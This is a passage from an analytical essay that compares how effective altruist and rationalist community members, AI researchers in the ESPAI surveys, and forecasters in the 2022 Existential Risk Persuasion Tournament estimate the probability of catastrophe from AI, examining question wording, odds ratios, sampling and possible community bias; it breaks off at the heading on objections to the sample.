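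The wording of the estimates also varies. The list kept by AI Impacts shows an event and often a deadline beside each number, and it includes two estimates from Toby Ord. He gave a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI by 2120, and a 20% chance that humanity would not survive in control of its future if people create something more intelligent than themselves this century. The two estimates are consistent if he thinks there is about a 50% chance that people will do so, but a list with one number per person would omit one of them.

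PauseAI's *List of p(doom) values* gives one estimate for each of 22 named people and four groups, and ranks them alongside dangers such as Russian roulette and shark attacks. PauseAI campaigns for a halt to the development of more powerful AI, and the list ends by urging readers to join. The comparisons mix different periods, since the shark figure is a yearly risk and most of the P(doom) figures have no time limit. The list uses means for Bensinger's respondents and for a large sample of machine-learning researchers. A note gives the machine-learning researchers' medians as 5–10%, depending on the question, but the ranking uses their mean, which is higher.

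### Sorting one list by community tie

Wikipedia's table of P(doom) estimates listed 39 people in autumn 2026, and sorting them shows how much the results depend on who is included. This comparison treats a range as its midpoint and an answer such as "above 90%" as 90%. It leaves out Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind because their entries give the risk only as above zero.

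Under a narrow rule, people have a community tie if they helped found either movement or are listed in the table with a role at MIRI, Open Philanthropy or the Center for Applied Rationality, a rationalist training organisation. Seven qualify: Andrew Critch, Holden Karnofsky, William MacAskill, Zvi Mowshowitz, Toby Ord, Roman Yampolskiy and Eliezer Yudkowsky. A wider rule adds seven more whose descriptions mention AI safety, alignment or reducing AI risk.

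| Rule | People with a tie | Their median | Everyone else | Their median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 7 | 70% | 30 | 19% |
| Wide | 14 | 60% | 23 | 15% |

People with a tie give much higher estimates under both rules, but neither rule sorts everyone sensibly. The narrow rule counts Paul Christiano and Evan Hubinger as outsiders, although both advised Bensinger on the wording of his survey. The wide rule leaves out Max Tegmark, Connor Leahy and Daniel Kokotajlo, who are prominent in AI safety and have estimates of 75% or more. Counting those three as having a tie would change the medians to 75% for people with a tie and 11% for those without.

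The narrow group has only seven people, so adding one can change its median substantially. Scott Alexander would qualify as a founder of the rationalist community, but he isn't in the table. PauseAI's list places him below PauseAI's own founder, whose entry implies an estimate of 40%. Including Alexander would lower the group's median from 70% to 60%.

Estimates within the narrow group also differ by community. The four people with ties to MIRI or the Center for Applied Rationality all give 70% or above. MacAskill and Ord, who helped found effective altruism, give 1–10% and 10%. Karnofsky, who used to run Open Philanthropy, gives 10–90%. The median of those three is 10%, lower than the median for people with no tie. Three people can't represent effective altruism, but a writer could use this table to show that the movement's leaders are either more or less worried than outsiders, depending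 on whether the MIRI names are included.

Karnofsky wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the chance of AI takeover below 10% or above 90%, assuming that someone develops transformative AI very soon. His entry takes the midpoint, 50%, which he never gave as an estimate. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, has a personal impression above 50% but lowers it to 10–20% when he takes other people's opinions into account. Christiano's entry is a 50% chance that humanity irreversibly spoils its future within ten years of building powerful AI. His estimate for extinction is about 20%.

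Nine of the 39 entries in the table have no date, including those of Yudkowsky, MacAskill and Elon Musk, and some others have misleading dates. The table dates Shane Legg's estimate to May 2025, but the estimate comes from a LessWrong interview in May 2011. Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave his 5–50% more than a decade before ChatGPT, and it appears alongside other people's estimates from 2026. The table dates Ord's 10% to 2023, but he published the same figure in 2020.

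Opinions can change a lot over such periods. Hendrycks went from about 20% to above 80% in two years, so a list that still used his earlier estimate would understate his current view by about 60 points. Old quotations most distort a comparison between members and outsiders when one group's quotations are older than the other's, and we can't check whether they are because dates are missing.

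## How AI researchers outside the communities answer

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is the main source on what AI researchers outside the two communities think. AI Impacts has run it four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The team collected the latest answers in December 2024, before the Summit poll, but didn't publish them until September 2026.

### The December 2024 survey

AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in 2023 at any of six leading venues, five conferences and one journal. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, 2,052 people replied, and 1,580 remained after the team removed those it had invited by mistake.

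The general question was how likely future advances in AI are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. AI Impacts also asked two variants of the question. Across all three wordings, 51% of the 1,489 respondents put the chance at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more.

AI researchers disagree even more than community members do. The political writer Richard Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, gives the quartiles of the 2024 answers as 1%, 10% and 25%. The odds at the upper quartile are 33 times those at the lower, compared with about 17 times in the 2024 LessWrong census and 6 times at the Summit. Three-quarters of respondents put the chance at 1% or more, which is a lot for an event of this kind, so Hanania's conclusion that the field can't agree on anything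 is a little strong.

It isn't clear how much of the 10% is for extinction. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, acknowledges in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the question doesn't separate extinction from severe disempowerment. She sees some signs that extinction accounts for a small part, because some respondents wrote in about other disasters and AI researchers she hears from often worry more about those than about extinction. In 2024, 83% of respondents thought that AI making it easier to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly chosen goals.

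Researchers' answers about policy also show less alarm than a 10% chance of catastrophe might suggest. AI Impacts asked which pace of AI development over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic, and 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. Those who chose a faster pace may be the ones who put the chance of catastrophe at 1% or less. If they aren't, some researchers either expect enormous benefits or don't put much weight on their own estimates.

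### Earlier editions and the effect of wording

The first edition was much smaller. The team contacted 1,634 authors from two machine-learning conferences, and 352 responded, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). The 2022 edition used the same two conferences. For the 2023 edition, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), AI Impacts expanded to six venues.

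The last column gives the year by which respondents saw a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The 2016 risk figure is for "extremely bad" outcomes, with extinction given as the example. The other risk figures are for the general question.

| Edition | Respondents | Median risk | Year with a 50% chance of HLMI |
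|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 5% | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 5% | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 5% | 2047 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 |

Between 2022 and 2023, the date by which researchers expected high-level machine intelligence moved twelve years closer, but their median risk estimate did not change. A year later, the date moved by only five years and the median risk estimate doubled. Researchers' views on timing therefore don't explain the rise in their risk estimates very well.

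In 2022, some respondents got a narrower question, which counted only catastrophes that result from "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". Their median was 10%, twice the 5% for the general question. The general question's median should have been at least as high, because that question covers every catastrophe in the narrower one, along with others such as deliberate misuse of AI. AI Impacts assigns the wordings at random, so the two groups should differ only by chance, but the narrower question again had the higher median in 2023, with a much larger sample.

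Losing control of an AI system may be easier to picture than a disaster caused by "future AI advances". That would be the error the LessWrong census organiser was looking for with his questions about tariffs and spending cuts.

Rounding makes the wording effect look larger than it is. People tend to answer with round numbers such as 1%, 5% or 10%, so a median can stay at 5% for years and then jump to 10%. In the peer-reviewed paper on the 2023 edition, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart reported that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. Only the question about losing control had a median of 10%, so the 51% must be for that question. Its median was double the others, but the share of respondents answering 10% or more was at most 13 percentage points higher.

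The rise between 2023 and 2024 should be read with the same caution. On the general question, the median rose from 5% to 10%, an odds ratio of 2.1, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%, an odds ratio of about 1.2. Across the three wordings in 2024, only 51% of respondents answered 10% or more, so removing a few dozen high answers from the 1,489 would bring the median below 10%. Researchers probably became somewhat more worried, but these figures are poor evidence that their worry doubled.

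In 2023 the median estimate was 5% whether the question covered the next 100 years or had no time limit. Respondents may expect any catastrophe to come within a century, or the time limit may change their estimates too little to show up in rounded answers.

Respondents are even less consistent about dates. The 2024 sample gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2042, but those who estimated when machines could take over every occupation gave 2098. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every occupation too. Portfolio reports that the survey team doesn't know why the dates are 56 years apart. Grace says that experts' predictions are inconsistent and unreliable. She says they are still worth collecting because people used to claim that nobody working in AI was worried about extinction, and even rough guesses are enough to refute that.

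### The dispute over funding and framing

The best evidence about outsiders comes from AI Impacts, which is itself close to the communities and whose team many studies would count as members. It has received money from donors with EA views, and critics suspect that its questions reflect those donors' interest in extinction. The affiliations Grace could list when she tried out different invitations in 2022 included MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, two of the organisations in Bensinger's survey.

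Grace says funding for this kind of work has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please anyone. Much of the money pays respondents $50 each, which persuades more people to take part. She thinks it would be odd to spend about $100,000 on reducing bias and then introduce some on purpose. This is a good answer to an accusation of deliberate distortion, but it is less convincing against the worry that people who think a lot about extinction will write questions that seem neutral mainly to them. Funding may also have been easy to find because the donors share the team's interests.

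Grace has more evidence to offer on framing. Before each survey, test respondents think aloud as they answer so that the team can learn how they understand the questions. In 2023, half the respondents rated everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before the survey first mentioned extinction. The questions have barely changed since 2016, and the median answer to each version of the risk question was 5% or 10%. Grace also compared response rates for 2022 invitations with different logos, including MIRI's, and all were 8–9% before reminders. She warns that this was not a careful experiment.

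All these versions mention extinction, though, and ask for a percentage. An experiment by Karger and colleagues (2023), which Grace discusses, suggests that the format could matter a great deal. The researchers gave people examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked for the chance of extinction in the form "1 in X". The estimates were nearly a million times lower than with the usual format.

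Grace doubts that AI researchers who write 5% mean a chance as small as one in a million, since someone who believed that and felt obliged to enter a whole number would write 0 or 1. She also notes that many respondents answered 10% or 50%, and it would be strange if those answers were sincere and the 5% answers were confused. Her argument makes it unlikely that the percentage format explains the whole median, but it can't rule out a smaller effect. AI Impacts could test for one by having a random group of respondents answer in the "1 in X" format.

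If the survey team's outlook has raised the ESPAI figures, researchers outside the communities are less worried than the survey suggests, and the gap between their estimates and members' estimates is larger than reported. The complaint about EA influence is a reason to distrust the outsiders' estimates, but it doesn't help explain why members' estimates are higher.

In the comments on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a forum user argued that with a 15% response rate the results could be biased, since researchers who see little risk may not have opened the survey. AI Impacts answers that the invitation doesn't mention risk, that about 95% of those who start the survey finish it, and that people who had given the subject little thought had the same median estimate as the whole sample, 5%.

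### Other surveys of AI researchers

Other teams have surveyed AI researchers without asking for a probability of extinction. O'Donovan and colleagues received responses from more than 4,000 researchers, about 50% more than the 2023 ESPAI, although AI Impacts puts their response rate at 4%. When respondents could describe their concerns in their own words, 3% named existential risk as their main concern, according to Portfolio.

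This does not contradict ESPAI, since a researcher can see a 10% chance that AI eventually causes a catastrophe and still be more concerned about deepfakes this year. The two results suggest that many researchers will give a sizeable probability if someone raises the subject, but seldom put it first on their own. People who answer at a meeting about existential risk have already had the subject raised.

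The news site Cybernews ran a more recent but far smaller survey, questioning 103 researchers online from 1 to 9 October 2026. All had published or contributed to papers on AI or machine learning. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30.4% found it very plausible that an AI system able to improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 33.3% found it somewhat plausible, and 7.8% found it not at all plausible.

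These shares can't be turned into a P(doom). A risk can be major without leading to catastrophe, and someone may call an event plausible whether they think its probability is 5% or 60%. Of the respondents, 48.5% expected AI to have a good effect on humanity in the long run, 19.4% a somewhat negative one and 9.7% an extremely negative one. With 103 respondents, the larger shares each have a margin of error of about nine or ten points. Still, worry about advanced AI was common among these researchers almost two years after the last ESPAI.

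Researchers surveyed in late 2019 for *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) put a 50% chance on human-level machine intelligence by 2060, very close to the dates of 2061 and 2059 from the ESPAI surveys before and after. They were also optimistic overall about the effect of such machines on society.

### Members' and outsiders' answers side by side

The table lists the surveys from both sides with the most similar questions. "Extinction or disempowerment" is short for the slightly different phrases used in the Summit survey and ESPAI.

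| Group | Survey | Date | Event | Cause | Time limit | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Clarke and colleagues | August 2020 | Existential catastrophe | AI | None | 10% |
| Members | *Existential risk from AI survey results* | May 2021 | Drastic loss of future value | AI not doing what its deployers intend | None | 30% |
| Members | LessWrong census | December 2023 | Death of over 90% of people | Any | 2100 | 35% |
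| Members | LessWrong census | Around the end of 2024 | Death of over 90% of people | Any | 2100 | 30% |
| Members | Summit | February 2026 | Extinction or disempowerment | Any | 2100 | 25% |
| Outsiders | ESPAI | 2022 | Extinction or disempowerment | AI | None | 5% |
| Outsiders | ESPAI | 2022 | Extinction or disempowerment | Loss of control of AI | None | 10% |
| Outsiders | ESPAI | October 2023 | Extinction or disempowerment | AI | None | 5% |
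| Outsiders | ESPAI | October 2023 | Extinction or disempowerment | AI | 100 years | 5% |
| Outsiders | ESPAI | December 2024 | Extinction or disempowerment | AI | None | 10% |

Until September 2026, anyone comparing the Summit with ESPAI had to use the 2023 edition, and the two surveys were 28 months apart. The odds ratio between 25% (odds of 1 to 3) and 5% (odds of 1 to 19) is 19/3, or about 6.3. Replacing the 5% with the December 2024 median of 10% lowers the odds ratio to 3.0, partly because rounded medians move in jumps.

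Even the newer comparison has several mismatches. The Summit question covered every cause, which raises the members' figure, but its deadline of 2100 lowers it. If the typical attendee would have answered 20% for AI alone, the odds ratio would be about 2.3. Using the means, 34% and 18.3%, also gives about 2.3. The 14 months between the two surveys could matter in either direction, because nobody has asked a similar sample the ESPAI question since.

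Clarke and colleagues asked about AI specifically and set no deadline, so their overall question is closer to ESPAI's. Their median of 10% against ESPAI's 5% gives an odds ratio of 2.1. They counted a broader set of outcomes than ESPAI and a very broad set of causes, both of which should have raised their figure. Their respondents answered about two years before the 2022 edition and three years before the 2023 one, but this probably makes little difference, since ESPAI's median was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. In 2022, AI Impacts got the same odds ratio among outsiders alone by changing the wording of the question.

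Bensinger's second question is a better match for the ESPAI question about losing control, because both describe AI systems that people fail to direct. Their medians, 30% and 10% respectively, give an odds ratio of 3.9. Excluding MIRI's staff and the people who named no employer lowers it to 3.2. However, Bensinger's question also covered drastic losses of value that involve neither extinction nor disempowerment.

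The LessWrong censuses are the best match by date. At the end of 2023 the medians were 35% for the census and 5% for ESPAI, an odds ratio of about 10. A year later they were 30% and 10%, an odds ratio of 3.9. The means changed less, from 42% to 39% for the census and from 16.2% to 18.3% for ESPAI, and the odds ratio between them fell from 3.7 to 2.9, so the medians don't show that the communities and the researchers were quickly converging. The census also covered more causes than ESPAI but a narrower event, so its figures could be too high or too low for the comparison.

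Most of these odds ratios lie between 2 and 4. The two largest, 6.3 and 10, both depend on the 2023 ESPAI median of 5%, which is only one step from 10% when people answer in round numbers. If the surveys represent their groups even roughly, a two- to fourfold gap in odds is real, but it is no bigger than the unexplained difference between the two 2021 surveys of AI risk specialists.

The two groups' estimates also overlap a good deal. About a quarter of the researchers in the 2024 ESPAI gave answers at least as high as the Summit median of 25%. At the Summit, a quarter of attendees gave 14% or less, not far above the researchers' median. A P(doom) of 15% is therefore weak evidence, by itself, of whether someone is a community member.

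Self-selection can produce a much larger gap than any of these. Kestin and Soares adapted the general ESPAI question for the audience at their Harvard event. Before the talk, the median answer fell in the 40–60% range, and the mean was 50.5%. Taking 50% as the median gives an odds ratio of 19 against the 2023 ESPAI. Kestin and Soares attribute the difference partly to who chose to attend, and partly to the word "unimpeded" in their question, the use of answer ranges, and more than two years of progress in AI.

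### Matching members and outsiders by profession

None of these comparisons matches people by profession. ESPAI goes only to published AI researchers, while the member surveys also reached strategists, governance specialists and, in the census, people in any line of work. Part of the gap could therefore be due to profession.

The closest match is the small group of technical safety researchers in *Existential risk from AI survey results*. On the first question, about too little technical safety research, at least 12 of the 15 answered 10% or more. In the 2023 ESPAI, 38% to 51% of respondents did so, depending on the question. Technical training alone evidently doesn't lower people's estimates to the typical researcher's level. But even if the 15 had been a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 52% to 96%. Technical safety researchers also chose a speciality that presupposes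 some danger.

Researchers could instead look for outsiders with experience of AI risk. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a panel of 272 experts from 37 countries, who qualified through at least two years in a relevant role or at least three substantial research contributions. These qualifications are closer to community members' expertise than a conference paper on image recognition is. But selection is again a problem, because experts could nominate colleagues and themselves, and the team could not calculate a response rate for the routes through which 109 of the 272 were recruited. Some of the experts may well belong to the communities.

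The ESPAI team thinks people at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented in its survey, because these companies publish less and less at the venues it uses. Palisade Research, a non-profit, has interviewed current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and some gave high estimates. Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about one half, and Neel Nanda of DeepMind put it at 10% or more. The interviewees are not typical employees, because Palisade approached people through its own contacts and safety teams are over-represented, as *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, an article on the Czech technology site SMARTmania, notes.

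In the 2023 ESPAI, AI Impacts asked respondents how much they had thought about the social impact of machines smarter than humans. Those who had thought about it "a little" or "very little" gave a median risk of 5%, the same as the whole sample. Those who had thought about it "a lot" or "a great deal" gave similar or somewhat higher answers. So the typical researcher's 5% doesn't seem to be explained by a lack of prior thought, although thinking about a subject occasionally is very different from spending a career on it.

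The same question limits how many respondents could have been community members. Only 10.3% said they had given the subject a great deal of thought, and Grace argues that nearly everyone in the AI safety community would say so. Even if all of them were members and all had answered above the median, removing them would shift the median to the answer previously at about the 45th percentile, which Grace calculates was still 5%. The overlap between the groups therefore can't have hidden much of the gap in 2023. It could matter more in 2024, when the median only just reached 10%.

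Median estimates for extinction or disempowerment were higher among respondents who did their undergraduate degree in Asia than among the others. The effective altruist and rationalist communities are strongest in the English-speaking world, so contact with them probably doesn't explain this group's answers. Outsiders can evidently reach substantial estimates without that contact.

The 2023 LessWrong census could help show how much of the gap between community members and AI researchers comes from profession, because 82 of its respondents worked in AI. No published analysis appears to give their estimates separately. They answered about two months after the ESPAI respondents, and 82 people should be enough to tell a median near 35% from one near 5%. If they were as worried as other LessWrong readers, profession could not account for much of the gap. If their answers were closer to those of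 ESPAI's researchers, a good part of the gap might come from comparing AI researchers with people in other jobs.

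## How forecasters inside and outside the communities compare

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), experts and superforecasters answered the same questions, which avoids the differences in wording and deadline that make the surveys hard to compare. The organisers did not set out to compare community members with outsiders, but about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Part of the disagreement between the two groups may therefore be between the communities and everyone else.

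### How the tournament worked

The tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, which organised it. Some accounts swap the two numbers. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, puts the number of superforecasters at 80, but her table includes answers from 88.

Of the experts, 32 specialised in AI, 12 in biological risks, 12 in nuclear weapons and 9 in climate change, while the other 15 studied long-run risks in general. The organisers approached research groups, university departments and companies. They also advertised on blogs, Twitter and the EA Forum, where William MacAskill endorsed the project. Independent analysts judged the applicants' expertise from their publications and work history. Participants were to spend at least three hours a week on the tournament for 12 to 16 weeks, in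 return for $2,000 to $10,000 depending on their engagement and accuracy.

In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), one of the organisers said his team had spent about six months on definitions. They defined "extinction" from AI as AI wiping out humanity or reducing the world's population below 5,000, and "catastrophe" as AI killing more than 10% of people within five years. Both definitions are narrower than the "extinction or disempowerment" used in ESPAI and the Summit survey, because neither covers a loss of control in which few people die.

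The tournament had four stages:

1. Each participant made forecasts alone, without seeing anyone else's.
2. Participants joined teams of their own kind, superforecasters with superforecasters and experts with experts, and revised their forecasts after discussion.
3. The organisers merged the teams, so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other, and asked for another revision.
4. Each team looked at the other teams' forecasts and could revise its own again.

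Participants also explained their reasoning in writing at every stage, producing more than five million words in total. Everyone answered the main questions about risks to humanity by 2030, 2050 and 2100, plus a random selection of shorter-range questions on topics such as AI spending and the future of democracy.

It is hard to reward people for accurate forecasts about 2100, and impossible to pay them if humanity goes extinct. For questions beyond 2030, the organisers therefore used "reciprocal scoring", which rewards people for predicting what other participants will say. Suppose a superforecaster thinks the risk is 5%, but expects the typical superforecaster to say 0.5% and the typical expert 3%. She enters all three numbers, and her score depends on how close the last two are to the groups' actual answers. The organisers hope that people who are good at predicting others' answers are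 also good at forecasting. They also gave prizes for explanations that persuaded others.

### What the two groups estimated

These are the medians for AI that Hadshar reports, from 88 superforecasters and 29 or 30 AI experts, with the odds ratios added.

| Event | Deadline | Superforecasters | AI experts | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 35 |
| Catastrophe | 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 7 |
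| Catastrophe | 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 6 |
| Extinction | 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 |
| Extinction | 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 |
| Extinction | 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |

Most of the survey comparisons between members and outsiders gave odds ratios between 2 and 4, so the XPT groups were further apart, even though both answered the same questions. The XPT groups disagreed most about the near future, but the 2030 figures deserve little weight because few people can tell a one-in-a-million chance from a 1-in-5,000 chance. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that nobody knows how best to ask about such small probabilities.

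The definition of the event affects the estimates about as much as expertise does. The same AI experts gave 3% for extinction and 12% for catastrophe, an odds ratio of 4.4. Their 3% is also lower than the 5% from the 2022 ESPAI, although ESPAI's researchers probably had fewer ties to effective altruism. ESPAI's figure is probably higher because it counted disempowerment and had no deadline.

Although the superforecasters' figures for AI were low, they gave it a higher chance of causing extinction than any other danger, five times their figure for nuclear war. They considered nuclear war more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or 100 new researchers, among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share.

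A survey after the tournament asked participants to assume that someone builds AGI by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% on this assumption, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The odds ratio between the groups fell from about 9 to 6, so doubts about whether AGI will arrive in time account for only a small part of the disagreement. Extending the deadline for extinction to 2200 narrowed the gap more, giving medians of 3% and 7% and an odds ratio of 2.4. The earlier estimates were for extinction from AI, but the later questions did not specify AI as the cause, so the two sets are only roughly comparable.

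The gap between experts and superforecasters also appears in forecasts about nuclear war. Nuclear experts put the chance of extinction from nuclear war by 2100 at about 0.5%, against 0.07% for the superforecasters, an odds ratio of about 7. This gap is much smaller than the AI gap in percentage points, but nearly the same relative to the size of the estimates. For asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural causes, both groups answered about 0.004%. Karger took this as evidence that experts don't exaggerate every risk, and that the groups disagree where history offers no reliable frequencies.

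The nuclear experts also gave a higher chance of extinction from nuclear war than the superforecasters did, which counts against attributing the whole AI gap to effective altruism. Toby Ord, one of the movement's founders, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war by 2120 at 0.1%, well below the nuclear experts' figure for extinction alone. His influence would therefore have moved their estimates closer to the superforecasters'. However, there were only about a dozen nuclear experts, and they may have overestimated the danger for reasons unrelated to the AI experts' high numbers.

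### Four months of argument

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed account of the tournament, found that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. In a smaller follow-up in 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI, and their views also converged little.

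The disagreement between the two sides would be puzzling if they weighed each other's evidence as ideal reasoners would. Karger and colleagues suspect that people looked for support for what they already believed, which is easier when forecasts can't be checked for decades. The researchers found that participants who were very worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. These participants also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

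Neither observation shows who is right. Someone who thinks the danger begins once AI surpasses humans has no reason to make alarming forecasts for the year ahead. But people whose acquaintances mostly share their worry can be expected to overestimate how worried others are.

In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, participants gave more ordinary reasons for the stalemate. Several said the discussion took place in slow written threads, among teams of about a dozen mostly anonymous people. One recalled waiting more than a week for replies, and by then he had forgotten his own reasoning. Another had wanted to set up calls to explore the disagreements. Among the experts, 51% dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

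Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more concerned about AI than most. He thought the organisers had spread the debate too thinly over 59 questions, and would have preferred to concentrate on a few points, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. Many superforecasters suspected that recent AI progress was hype. McCluskey admits that after so much time on LessWrong, he had almost forgotten that intelligent people believed this and was unprepared to answer them.

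Scott Alexander, an insider and the author of the post, had put the chance of extinction from AI at 33% before he saw the same numbers. He felt some obligation to defer to the tournament because it combined experts with proven forecasters, but McCluskey's account of the sceptics' arguments made him less willing to do so. He lowered his estimate to 20–25%, which is still about seven times the AI experts' figure and more than fifty times the superforecasters'.

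The organisers found that forecasters with the best reciprocal scores gave low estimates of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100. The median was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24% among the top fifth of experts, both below the 0.38% for superforecasters overall. This seems to favour the lower estimates, if people who understand others' views also judge distant risks well.

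But someone whose own estimate is typical has an advantage in guessing the typical estimate, whether or not it is correct. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. The superforecasters scored higher because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, and Hadshar points out that they form a small social circle and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together. The top fifth of experts was also only five people. The short-range questions don't show whose estimates of existential risk are better either, since the Forecasting Research Institute later found no correlation between accuracy on them and beliefs about existential risk.

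### How much could meetup attendance explain?

The meetup attendance percentages are self-reported, and imply that roughly 34 of the 80 experts and 8 of the 89 superforecasters had attended. Hadshar's tables separate forecasters by type and by reciprocal score, but don't give estimates for attenders and non-attenders. A calculation with invented numbers can at least show how far the forecasts of attenders and non-attenders would have to differ for attendance to explain the gap between experts and superforecasters.

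This calculation treats the medians as means and assumes that only meetup attendance affects a person's estimate. To give attendance the largest possible role, it also assumes that everyone who had never been to a meetup answered 0%. The 9% of superforecasters who had been to one would then have to average 4.2% to produce the group's 0.38% (0.09 × 4.2%). If the 42% of experts who had attended also averaged 4.2%, the experts as a whole would average 1.8% (0.42 × 4.2%).

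The AI experts' actual figure was 3%, so on these assumptions attendance alone can't explain the gap. It explains even less if the non-attenders gave a more realistic answer. If non-attenders gave 0.2%, for example, attenders would have to average 2.2%, and the experts' figure would be about 1%.

The same method gives a closer match for catastrophe. Attenders would have to average 23.7% to produce the superforecasters' 2.13%, and the experts would then average 9.9%, not far below their actual 12%.

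This arithmetic is seriously limited because the 42% covers experts in every field, and the share among the AI experts could be higher. About 71% of the AI experts, or 23 of the 32, would have to be attenders to produce 3%. That would leave about 11 attenders among the other 48 experts, which is possible. For catastrophe, about half the AI experts would have to be attenders.

A group's median also isn't a weighted average of its subgroups' medians, and this could reverse the conclusion. Suppose every attender gave a higher estimate than every non-attender. The superforecasters' overall median would then fall at about the 55th percentile of their non-attenders, who made up 91% of the group. The experts' overall median would fall at about the 86th percentile of their non-attenders, who made up only 58%. If non-attenders in both groups had the same distribution of estimates, with 0.38% at the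 55th percentile and 3% at the 86th, attendance alone would produce the entire gap.

Such a spread is plausible because opinions about AI risk vary widely: the lower and upper quartiles in the 2024 ESPAI were 1% and 25%. It is much less plausible that every expert who had attended a meetup was more worried than every expert who had not. The organisers could check by comparing the individual answers of the 34 or so experts who had attended with those of the 46 who had not. Only eight superforecasters had attended, which is too few to learn much from.

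Even if people who attended meetups were more worried, the meetups might not be the reason. A single visit is weak evidence of membership, and attendance is hard to separate from work on existential risk. In the year before the tournament, 44% of the experts and 11% of the superforecasters had spent more than 200 hours working directly on causes related to existential risk. These shares are almost the same as those for meetup attendance. Using them in the first calculation gives the experts an average of 1.5%, so by that method work experience would account for nearly as much of the gap as community does.

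### Skilled forecasters with ties to the communities

Another approach is to look at forecasters of roughly equal skill who are closer to the communities. Members of Samotsvety, a small forecasting group with ties to effective altruism, published estimates of AI risk in September 2022, while the XPT was still running. Thirteen of them reportedly put the chance that misaligned AI would take over by 2100 at 25%.

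The 25% estimate for AI takeover and the XPT superforecasters' 0.38% estimate for human extinction give an odds ratio of 87. Much of this gap comes from comparing different events, since an AI system can take over without killing everyone. Ryan Greenblatt estimates that a takeover would lead to human extinction about a quarter of the time, which roughly converts the 25% to a 6% chance of extinction and lowers the odds ratio to 17. Matching the deadlines would probably lower it further, because Greenblatt allowed up to 300 years for the extinction and the XPT question stopped at 2100.

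On the same conversion, Samotsvety's odds are only about twice those of the XPT's AI experts, who estimated 3%. Its members' estimates therefore seem closer to the specialists' than to other forecasters', and skill at forecasting evidently doesn't guarantee a low estimate.

It is harder to say whether this is due to community or expertise. Samotsvety's members had probably spent longer thinking about AI than the typical XPT superforecaster, who had dozens of other questions to answer, and they may have understood the technology better. They also chose to join the group, and perhaps to work on this question, for reasons that could include already being worried. A group of 13 people is too small to separate these influences. A useful comparison would need forecasters with similar records and knowledge of AI, some with community ties and some without.

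In the EA Forum discussion *Tetlock on low AI xrisk*, one participant cited Samotsvety as a reason not to conclude that good forecasters think the risk is low. He thought its record looked better than he would expect from the median superforecaster, especially on AI. Another participant sarcastically suggested that he had a better way of sampling forecasters than Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research identified the superforecasters. The XPT sample was larger and its members had financial incentives, but neither fact shows that their forecasts about AI were more accurate.

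A commenter on the tournament announcement pointed to Alexander's own 2023 forecasting contest. Alexander had singled out Samotsvety, the forecasting site Metaculus and possibly the forecaster Peter Wildeford for strong performance, and all three had higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. The commenter acknowledged that the sample was tiny, that community ties could explain the pattern, and that he might have noticed it because he shared their worry.

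Anyone can join Metaculus, so its membership is mixed. Alexander reports that in summer 2022 its users put the chance of a global catastrophe from any cause at 30%, against 9% for the XPT superforecasters, and suggests that the site is especially popular with rationalists who worry about existential risk. The two groups were closer on AI. Alexander gives a Metaculus figure of 6% for an AI catastrophe, while Hadshar lists one of 3.99% for AI reducing the population by more than 10% by 2100. Both figures fall between the XPT superforecasters' 2.13% and the AI experts' 12%. This is consistent with mixed membership, but Metaculus users also differ in skill and in how much they know about AI.

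### Objections to the sample

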